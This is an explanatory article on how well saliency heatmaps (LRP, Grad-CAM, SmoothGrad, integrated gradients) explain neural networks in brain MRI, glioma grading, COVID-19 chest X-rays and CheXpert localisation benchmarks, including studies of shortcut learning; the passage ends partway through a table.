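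Eitel and colleagues then replaced the lesions with the average brightness of normal-looking white matter and trained the network again. Balanced accuracy fell to 70%, but the AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, so the network could still rank most patients above most controls. Relevance moved towards the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Eitel and colleagues attribute this shift to the damage MS causes there outside visible lesions. However, the patients were on average five years older than the controls, and age also changes the brain. A heatmap cannot separate the two explanations, because it marks a place without showing what the network detected there.

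They also compared LRP with gradient times input, which multiplies each voxel's gradient by its value, and the two methods gave very similar maps. This similarity is limited support for LRP, because the methods are equivalent under certain assumptions. For the neuron in the worked example, the gradients are the weights, 3 and −1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and −2, just as the basic rule does. A more informative test used an untrained network with random weights. LRP produced only tiny values at scattered voxels, so the clusters in the final maps depended on what the network had learned.

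### Larger samples and a map from 77 studies

In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2021), Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues trained a network on scans from 663 people and tested it on scans from 1,655 others. They also built a web viewer for its LRP maps. Users can choose a patient and a version of the network, click a bright cluster to see its brain region and size, and use sliders to hide weak or very small clusters. The viewer makes it easy to see how much a map depends on its display settings.

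The hippocampus again stood out. In the German test group, its relevance had a correlation of −0.87 with its volume. Dyrba and colleagues also trained ten versions of the network, each on a different nine-tenths of the training data, and the correlation ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across these versions. They detected dementia about equally well, so networks with similar accuracy can depend on the hippocampus to quite different degrees, and a developer who examined only one might easily misjudge the others.

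They also compared the network with hippocampal volume alone, which commercial software can already measure. The table shows AUCs for separating healthy people from those with Alzheimer's dementia and from those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), which often precedes dementia.

| Test group | Dementia, volume | Dementia, network | MCI, volume | MCI, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-3 (North America) | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
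| AIBL (Australia) | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| DELCODE (Germany) | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

A network with about 700,000 weights did hardly better than a single measurement. Dyrba and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest, but did not test, that such networks may be more useful for telling different kinds of dementia apart, where doctors lack a clear marker.

In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise dementia, made LRP maps for individual people, and then followed patients with mild cognitive impairment over time. The maps helped to forecast who would develop dementia, adding to what the network's score alone predicted. This is better evidence for the maps than a resemblance to textbook anatomy, because the patients' later diagnoses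 could have contradicted the forecasts. The study does not show that doctors would make better decisions with the maps.

In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, a 2022 preprint of a paper published in 2023, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues measured how well heatmaps agree with earlier research. They combined 77 comparisons of brain tissue in patients and healthy people, none using ADNI scans, into one map of where the disease causes tissue loss. They then trained networks on 502 people from ADNI and averaged the heatmaps of the most accurate design. They compared average heatmaps with the map of tissue loss using the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes.

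LRP, integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM (which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map) all matched the research map better than the weights of a simpler linear classifier did. Integrated gradients matched it best. But Wang and colleagues ran LRP with β = 0.5, while Böhle and colleagues had found β values near zero more biologically meaningful, so another setting might have changed the ranking. The comparison also used averages over many people, which can match well even when individual maps are poor.

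### Does a familiar map mean a sound model?

Many of these studies take a heatmap that marks areas Alzheimer's is known to damage as proof that the network has learned to recognise the disease. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a 2024 review, notes that the hippocampus and other temporal structures turned up consistently in the Alzheimer's studies it covers. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because those studies trained their networks on ADNI scans and any quirk of that collection could affect them all.

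Heatmaps can also match known anatomy easily, because Alzheimer's eventually affects much of the brain. Böhle and colleagues could cite earlier research for temporal, frontal and parietal areas alike. Their guided backpropagation maps also marked mostly known regions, even though they argue that those maps do not show evidence for the disease. Matching known anatomy therefore cannot show whether to believe relevance propagation or guided backpropagation.

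Even a faithful heatmap of the right area may hide a shortcut. Before training, researchers often use software to delete the skull and other tissue around the brain, a step called skull-stripping. There is good reason to do this, as *A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer's Disease Early Discovery* found that its heatmaps sometimes marked bone or even areas outside the skull. But the deletion leaves a sharp artificial edge around the brain. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022) warned that networks might use this edge, and that the software may place it differently in patients and healthy people.

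In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,980 ADNI scans, half from patients and half from controls matched for age and sex. They trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the scans, with and without the skull. Two versions kept the original shades of grey. In the other six, every voxel became black or white depending on whether it was brighter than a threshold, which removed the contrast between grey and white matter. The table gives average accuracy.

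| | Original greys | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With skull | 71.1% | 62.5% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| Skull removed | 81.6% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by ten points. Removing the shades of grey as well made little difference, even at the low threshold, which leaves nearly a white silhouette of the brain. In the LRP maps of the skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance was at the brain's edge. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied heavily on the outline created by skull-stripping.

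This may not count as a shortcut, because a shrunken brain has a different outline and the network may have been crudely measuring real tissue loss. At the higher thresholds, the images also showed the ventricles and the hippocampus. The experiment shows that the network didn't need the finer texture of the tissue, but not that the outline is unrelated to the disease. In practice, the network's answers may change when a hospital uses different skull-stripping software.

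*A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection*, also from 2025, reports that skull-stripping raised an MRI classifier's accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributes the gain to removing irrelevant information. That may be right, but the gain could also have come from an artificial edge left by the stripping. Wang and colleagues also removed the skull, and Dyrba and colleagues trained their network only on grey matter maps. Both groups' heatmaps agreed with known anatomy, but this does not rule out that their networks relied partly on the brain's outline.

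A heatmap that marks the hippocampus is only weak evidence that a network can be trusted, though marking the skull is a good reason to distrust it. Changing the scan and measuring how the network's score responds gives stronger evidence. Dyrba and colleagues did this by simulating a 50% loss of grey matter inside a three-centimetre cube, which they moved across a healthy person's brain. The Alzheimer's score rose when the loss was in areas that the average LRP map had marked. This supports the map directly, although they tested only one brain because the calculation was so slow.

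### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Dyrba and colleagues proposed that clinicians should now assess how such maps could help them. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with a different brain disease and a different heatmap method. Thirty-five neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, graded gliomas, tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells. For each of 25 MRI scans, they decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive type, or a grade II or III glioma. They first answered unaided, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing a heatmap.

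The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad. Plain gradient maps are often speckled because gradients change erratically with tiny changes in the image, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, calculates a gradient map for each, and averages the maps. Jin and colleagues chose it from 16 methods because it scored best on faithfulness to their network.

The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. The gain from the answer was statistically significant (P = 0.002), but the further gain from the heatmap was not (P = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0%, so the surgeons did about as well with its help as it did by itself. As with the retinal photographs in 2019, nearly all the benefit came from the answer. Ud Din and colleagues find a similar pattern in their wider review, where heatmaps and other attribution methods improved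 clinicians' opinions of an AI more often than they clearly improved clinicians' decisions.

The surgeons rarely changed their minds after seeing a heatmap. They did so in 13 of 759 decisions, and 4 of the 13 changes (31%) were from right to wrong. After seeing the AI's answer, they had changed 44 decisions, 8 of them (18%) for the worse. Four bad changes are too few to show that heatmaps are more misleading than answers. Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong is more revealing:

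| Surgeons' wrong decisions | Unaided | AI's answer | Answer plus heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 39 | 47 | 46 |

When the AI was right, its answer led the surgeons to correct 36 of their 94 errors, but when it was wrong, it led them to abandon 8 of their 50 correct decisions. The heatmaps reduced the number of wrong decisions in the latter cases by only one, from 47 to 46.

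The appearance of the heatmap was apparently a poor guide to whether the AI was right. The surgeons rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgment from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.1. Among four examples that Jin and colleagues show, one heatmap for a correct answer averaged 3.1, while one for an incorrect answer averaged 6.7. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the examples and raise a doubt about the reference grade of the tumour in the second of these cases.

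The study may have underestimated the value of the heatmaps because the surgeons always saw them last, after committing to an answer twice, and people are often reluctant to revise a decision. Jin and colleagues suggest varying the order in future experiments. They also failed to recruit any radiologists, who read such scans routinely and might use a heatmap differently.

Before each heatmap appeared, the surgeons said whether they wanted to see it. Two-thirds wanted one for fewer than 30% of the scans, while a fifth wanted one for more than 70%. They were more likely to want one when the AI disagreed with them. Their trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they had used it with heatmaps on the 25 scans.

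Some surgeons found the heatmaps useful for locating features they might have missed. But they also wanted to know what the AI had detected in a highlighted area and why it mattered. One surgeon wondered whether a bright patch marked dead tissue in the middle of the tumour. The surgeon then noticed more dead tissue nearby that the heatmap had not highlighted, and called the result "just confusing".

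## COVID-19 chest X-rays and the discovery of shortcuts

In early 2020, hospitals were short of laboratory tests for COVID-19, while chest X-rays were quick, cheap and widely available. Within months, researchers had published networks that seemed to detect the disease on X-rays almost perfectly, but a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcut learning as a major reason.

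It was debatable whether the brain's outline counted as a shortcut in skull-stripped brain scans. COVID-19 X-rays were a clearer case, because a letter printed on the film cannot be a sign of infection. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of network described in recent studies and examined what it had learned.

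### Where the X-rays came from

Few hospitals had released X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so researchers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the scanner, the cropping or the lettering, then predicted the diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues assembled two collections, the first of them in the usual way. Its negative images came from ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, which held 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. About three in four of the GitHub images showed a COVID-19 patient, and none of the hospital's did. With these numbers, a program that recognised only the source of each image would reach an AUC above 0.999.

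The second collection was meant to be fairer, since all its images came from Spain's Valencia region and the same research team had published them. The 96,270 negative images came from one hospital (the PadChest set), while the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period (the BIMCV-COVID-19+ set).

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each collection and tested them on new images from the same sources and on images from the other collection. The table gives the AUCs.

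| Trained on | Tested on same sources | Tested on other collection |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and GitHub | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

They describe the first drop as a loss of half the network's performance. This is about right if measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, because the margin above it fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The Valencia network lost even more, so taking all the images from one region did not remove the problem.

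A fall in AUC does not prove that a network used shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. One was that large networks might be especially prone to picking up irrelevant cues, but two simpler models also did much worse on the other collection. Another was that the task might have differed, because X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had normal lungs. When the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the AUC on the other collection rose from 0.70 to just 0.74.

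### What the attribution maps marked

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, an extension of integrated gradients. The usual black baseline suits X-rays badly, because healthy lung is itself nearly black and would get almost no attribution. Expected gradients instead draws many baselines from a set of real images and averages the results:

φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

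Here x′ is a randomly chosen baseline image and α is a random fraction between 0 and 1. DeGrave and colleagues used COVID-negative training images as baselines, so each map shows what made an X-ray score differently from those images.

The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, as expected. But they also frequently highlighted the laterality marker, the letter that radiographers place on the film to show which side is left or right. Its style differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. On the GitHub images, the maps highlighted arrows and other annotations that journal authors had added. Other highlighted areas were the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19. In one positive X-ray, the most strongly highlighted areas were the two bottom corners, outside the lungs.

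The researchers used 100 images that the network had classified as negative to test whether these maps showed what it relied on. In each image, they took the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution and replaced them with the matching pixels from an average COVID-19 X-ray. This changed the network's score more than replacing the same number of random pixels did. The maps therefore reflected something the network used, although the test does not show that every highlighted area mattered.

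### Generated images and edited ones

The second line of evidence came from DeGrave and colleagues' use of CycleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images. A generator network turns a negative X-ray into a positive-looking one, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish the result from real positive X-rays. A second pair does the same in the opposite direction. Training also penalises the generators if a negative image converted to positive and back differs from the original, which keeps the patient's anatomy recognisable. The changes made during conversion are differences between the two groups of images.

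The generators made the lungs hazier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, so the images contained real signs of the disease. But the generators also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. When the researchers ran their COVID-19 classifiers on the converted images, the predictions reliably changed to match.

This confirms that the generators had altered features the classifiers relied on. It does not show which ones, because the lungs, the markers and the borders all changed together. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited single features by hand. They swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the network's output in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of COVID-19. Converted to probabilities, the results are striking:

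| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2 |
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | above 99.99% | about 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray with shoulders moved to the top corners | about 1 in 76,000 | about 0.8% |

A printed letter changed the network's output from near certainty that a patient was healthy to roughly even odds. The network still classified the positive X-ray as positive without its own marker, so other cues must have supported that answer. The researchers tried moving the shoulders because they sat higher in the positive images and the maps often highlighted them. Each edit changed the output significantly more than moving or swapping random patches of the same size. However, the table describes individual X-rays, and the comparison with random patches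 shows only that the edited area had an unusually large effect in that image, not how large the effect would be on average.

Testing at a new hospital would not expose every shortcut, because some cues are common to many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient positioning appeared in both collections, so part of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may have come from shortcuts. They suggest that the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks can recognise at unfamiliar hospitals, is another such cue. This is less convincing here, because front-to-back images were more common in the positive source in Valencia (58% against 5%) but less common in the positive source of the other collection (26% against 40%), so learning the cue from one collection would mislead a network on the other.

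DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure the share directly. They recommend collecting training images in the same way as the images the system will be used on, and argue that hospitals should not deploy such models without explainable AI.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

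Many imaging studies use a different method, Grad-CAM, which was the most common in the review by Ud Din and colleagues (20 of 51 studies). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for ordinary photographs. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to complex patterns but still roughly preserve where each pattern occurred in the image.

Call the feature maps A¹, A² and so on, and let y be the network's score for COVID-19 before its conversion to a value between 0 and 1. Grad-CAM first calculates how much y would change if each cell of a feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients over all Z cells of the map to get one weight for the whole map:

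αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

A positive weight means that the pattern in map k tends to raise the score. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Finally, software enlarges L to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four cells. Map 1 responds to hazy lung and has a weight of 0.5. Map 2 responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.25.

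| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 | −0.25 × map 2 | Sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap has one hot cell and three blank ones. The three are blank for different reasons, which a doctor could not tell from the heatmap. In the bottom left, the network detected nothing. In the top right, it found evidence against COVID-19, which Grad-CAM discarded. In the bottom right, it found evidence for and against the disease that cancelled out.

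Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values to show only what supports the chosen answer. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the negative areas for "cat" probably show the dog, and leaving them in made the maps worse at locating the cat. In medicine, however, doctors often need to see evidence against a disease. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the lung example, it would give 1 in the top right and 0 everywhere else, which would reveal the clear lung but still hide the conflicting evidence in the bottom right.

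Averaging the gradients can also mislead. Map 1 would still have a weight of 0.5 if its gradient were 2 in the bottom right cell and 0 in the other three. A small change in the top left cell would then have no effect on the score, yet Grad-CAM would still make that cell the hottest. This cannot happen in networks that average each final map and pass the averages to a single output layer, because every cell of a map then has the same gradient. DenseNet-121, the main network in the DeGrave study, works this way.

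The maps are also coarse. With 7 by 7 cells on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or a square 5 centimetres across on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide. A laterality marker and the tip of the lung beside it could easily share a cell. Enlarging the map blends neighbouring cells into smooth contours, which makes it look more precise than the 49 numbers behind it. Some networks give finer maps, such as the 14 by 14 cells in one that Selvaraju and colleagues used, but each cell still covers 16 by 16 pixels.

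To test how faithful Grad-CAM is to the model, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time and measured how the model's score changed. Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches had a correlation of 0.254 with the ranking by change in score. This was higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, but far below 1, which would mean full agreement.

Some COVID-19 papers treated a few heatmaps as proof that a model attends to relevant locations. *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* makes this claim in its captions for Grad-CAM maps of three CT slices. Three slices cannot establish this for a whole test set, and even a consistent match would not rule out shortcuts. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which relevance propagation marked areas that radiologists also considered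 important for COVID-19, but the researchers still found signs of dataset bias. Their system first separated the lungs from the rest of the X-ray, which makes it easier for a map to highlight relevant areas.

### Can a heatmap reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Selvaraju and colleagues had presented Grad-CAM as a way to discover bias. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It classified 82% of test images correctly, but the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

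It is hard to say how much of this researchers learned from the heatmaps, since many people would have suspected a gender bias in pictures of doctors and nurses. The same doubt applies to the COVID-19 networks. DeGrave and colleagues already knew that their networks failed on other hospitals' images, and they cite an earlier study in which networks used text on X-rays to detect pneumonia. The networks' use of shoulder position is more likely to have been a real discovery from the heatmaps.

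In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested the question by planting shortcuts in training images. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays from which a network had to estimate bone age. They gave the training images of one class a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the tag was a hospital's initials on every image of a child before puberty.

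To confirm that the network relied on the planted cue, they then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class with the cue. They classed networks that switched more than 85% of the time as flawed, and those that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue as sound. This let them test whether an explanation distinguished flawed networks from sound ones.

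The researchers tested four heatmap methods, but not Grad-CAM. The table shows how similar each method's maps of tagged hand X-rays were to an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and the researchers regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

| Method | Flawed network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
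| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound network. This makes the marker swaps in the COVID-19 study more important, because a highlighted laterality marker alone would have been weak evidence that the network relied on it.

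The opposite error arises when the person checking the network has only images without the tag, because a heatmap cannot mark something that is absent. On such images, three of the methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between flawed and sound networks (0.35 to 0.39), so the flaw did alter the maps. But a developer normally has no sound copy for comparison, and would have no reason to find the flawed network's maps odd.

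The blurred background was still harder to detect, and none of the four methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap can mark the location of a tag, but blur covers a large area, and a reader cannot tell from heat spread over the background that sharpness is the problem.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one type of shortcut. If a network can separate the COVID-positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, which supplied the positive images for DeGrave's Valencia collection. The results are compatible, because the problems in the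 Valencia collection could come from pairing BIMCV with another hospital's images, and a network that tests for sharpness would not detect a laterality marker. This method doesn't require heatmaps, but it can only find shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), how strongly they would recommend a network that classified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Some saw only the network's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues.

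For flawed networks, the median rating without explanations was 4, with or without the warning. Unwarned participants who saw any of the explanations gave a median of 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective because these participants did not clearly reject the flawed networks. Clear rejection is a fair standard for deployment, but the drop from 4 to 3 suggests that the explanations raised some doubt. Among warned participants, the median was 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps and fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how much a network's answers depend on a user-defined concept, such as "contains a tag". The participants were judging pictures of dogs, so these results don't show how physicians would respond to a biased AI.

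*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. A good score would mean that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but people would still have to notice it.

The results of the COVID-19 study and the planted-shortcut study can be reconciled because the two tested heatmaps under different conditions. DeGrave and colleagues were looking for visible shortcuts that were present in the test images, and they already knew from the fall in AUC that something was wrong. They also knew what a radiologist should look at and could edit the images to test each suspicion. When Adebayo and colleagues removed some of these advantages, the heatmaps were no longer reliable. A heatmap can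 therefore help to identify a visible shortcut once there is reason to look for one, but a heatmap that looks normal is poor evidence that no shortcut exists.

### A heatmap in the emergency department

Doctors also used AI heatmaps on real patients during the first wave of the pandemic. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that two emergency departments in Southern California introduced on 25 March 2020. It showed a coloured copy of each chest X-ray beside the original, about four minutes after the X-ray was taken. Over one month, research assistants remotely surveyed 45 physicians, who gave 202 responses about individual X-rays.

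In their review, Ud Din and colleagues cite the study by Carlile and colleagues as the field's key real-world test, and report that the physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. The original paper supports neither statement. The tool used segmentation: the network estimated the probability of pneumonia at every pixel, and the heatmap displayed those estimates directly, without a second method to explain them. Carlile and colleagues also never compared the physicians' diagnoses before and after they saw the heatmap.

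In 41 of the 202 responses (20%), respondents said that the tool had contributed to a medical decision. They could name several kinds of decision, and the most common were the treatment plan (12), further tests (11) and the time spent in the department (11). In six responses, they named the final diagnosis. Several physicians said that the tool had led them to order a COVID-19 test that came back positive, for patients who might otherwise have gone undiagnosed.

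The survey shows that a hospital can quickly put such a tool into a busy emergency department. In 178 of the 202 responses, physicians agreed that it was easy to use. They also reported that it seldom affected their decisions, but people do not always know what influenced them. Physicians could decline to answer, so enthusiasts or critics may be overrepresented. The study had no comparison group without the tool, and none that received the AI's estimate as a number without the colours, so it cannot separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI.

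The physicians may have been right to ignore the tool in many of the 161 cases where they reported that it had no influence. Its developers had trained it on X-rays from before the pandemic because no annotated COVID-19 images were available. It had a sensitivity of 82.8% and a specificity of 72.6%, so it would flag more than a quarter of X-rays without pneumonia. However, the researchers did not check the physicians' decisions against the patients' eventual diagnoses.

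## Chest X-ray benchmarks of heatmap quality

The COVID-19 heatmaps often highlighted places where there could be no disease, such as printed letters. Heatmaps can also be tested on X-rays that do show disease, by measuring how well the highlighted area matches the diseased area. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University published a benchmark that does this by comparing heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of the disease.

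The X-rays came from CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 images from 65,240 patients. The researchers trained three common networks (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4) and tested the heatmaps on 668 images from 500 other patients. They covered ten findings:

- in the lungs: airspace opacity, atelectasis (partial collapse), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), oedema and lung lesions such as nodules
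- around the lungs: pleural effusion (fluid) and pneumothorax (air)
- in the middle of the chest: an enlarged heart and a widened central shadow
- support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

They left out pneumonia because doctors cannot diagnose it from an X-ray alone.

Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients ran on all three networks. Relevance propagation, occlusion (which covers one patch of the image at a time), DeepLIFT and Eigen-CAM ran only on DenseNet121. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, and Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern that the last feature maps share.

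Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings independently, and their agreement with the reference served as the human benchmark. A heatmap could therefore do as well as a radiologist without matching the reference perfectly.

### Overlap and hits

To compare a heatmap with an outline, the researchers reduced the heatmap to the region where pixels were above a threshold. They then calculated intersection over union (IoU), the area the region and the outline share divided by the total area they cover together.

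Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels, the heatmap region covers 200, and 60 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 100 + 200 − 60 = 240 pixels, so the IoU is 60/240 = 0.25. The Dice score, which the Alzheimer's researchers used, would be 0.4 for the same overlap. A 400-pixel region containing the whole lesion would also have an IoU of 0.25, so IoU alone does not show whether a map missed part of the lesion or spread too far beyond it.

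The hit rate is a less strict measure: the share of images in which the heatmap's hottest pixel lies inside the reference outline. In the example, the map scores a hit if its hottest pixel is one of the 60 shared ones. The three radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, so the researchers could calculate a hit rate for them too.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally localised best. The table compares it with the three radiologists.

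| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesions | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
| Findings where heatmaps were significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where heatmaps were significantly better | 2 | 0 |

The two exceptions were atelectasis and consolidation. For consolidation, the heatmaps' IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. This is probably due more to the difficulty of outlining consolidation than to the quality of Grad-CAM, because a hazy area has no sharp border and two radiologists can easily outline it differently. The radiologists' highest IoU with the reference was only 0.72, for the enlarged heart.

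### Small and irregular findings

Heatmaps did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes. The researchers scaled size, elongation and rectangularity from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and estimated the change in IoU between the extremes. IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest findings to the largest. It fell by about 0.43 from the least elongated to the most, and by 0.26 from the most rectangular to the least. They analysed each property separately, so these effects may overlap.

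The likely reason is that the maps are coarse. The researchers point out that Grad-CAM produced a grid of only 14 by 14 cells for the whole X-ray. If the X-ray is 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 2.5 centimetres across, and a round nodule one centimetre across fills only an eighth of it. Even a map that marked only the right cell would have an IoU of about 0.13.

The coarseness of heatmaps cannot explain every miss. DenseNet121 recognised support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but its heatmaps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355, meaning that most of them peaked outside the device. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9.

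The researchers also found that overlap rose with the network's confidence, and suggested that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network is confident. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlation across all findings was 0.285, and it is partly a product of the method, because in this analysis the researchers blanked every map for which the network's score fell below a cut-off. In a separate analysis of hit rates, confidence made a clear difference for only four of the ten findings.

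### Four tests of trustworthiness

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used four tests of heatmaps, one of them localisation, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, a preprint of a paper published in 2021. They applied eight heatmap methods to two public X-ray collections, one labelled for pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one for pneumonia (14,863 images), using the networks InceptionV3 and DenseNet121.

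To measure localisation, they treated every pixel as a separate prediction. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. In the earlier example, precision is 60/200, or 30%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises both over all thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1.

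As a control, Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images into one picture and used it as the "heatmap" for every test patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
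| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but adds up whole regions instead of single pixels, beat the average outline. Grad-CAM did not beat it on either collection. Pneumonia tends to appear in similar places, so the average outline can score well even though it contains no information about the individual patient. A study that reports only the overlap of its heatmaps could therefore present a similar score as success.

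The networks in the last row learned from the outlines themselves, whereas the classifiers behind the heatmaps learned only from yes-or-no labels. The comparison is therefore unequal, but Arun and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that anyone who needs the location of a disease should train a network to find it.

The other three tests compare heatmaps with each other using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1, and images with no structural similarity score 0. Repeatability is the similarity between maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3, and reproducibility is the similarity between maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121. For both, the lower of two pass marks was 0.5. The third test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, which should change the map. The table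 shows the collections on which each method passed.

| Method | Beats average outline | Changes with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
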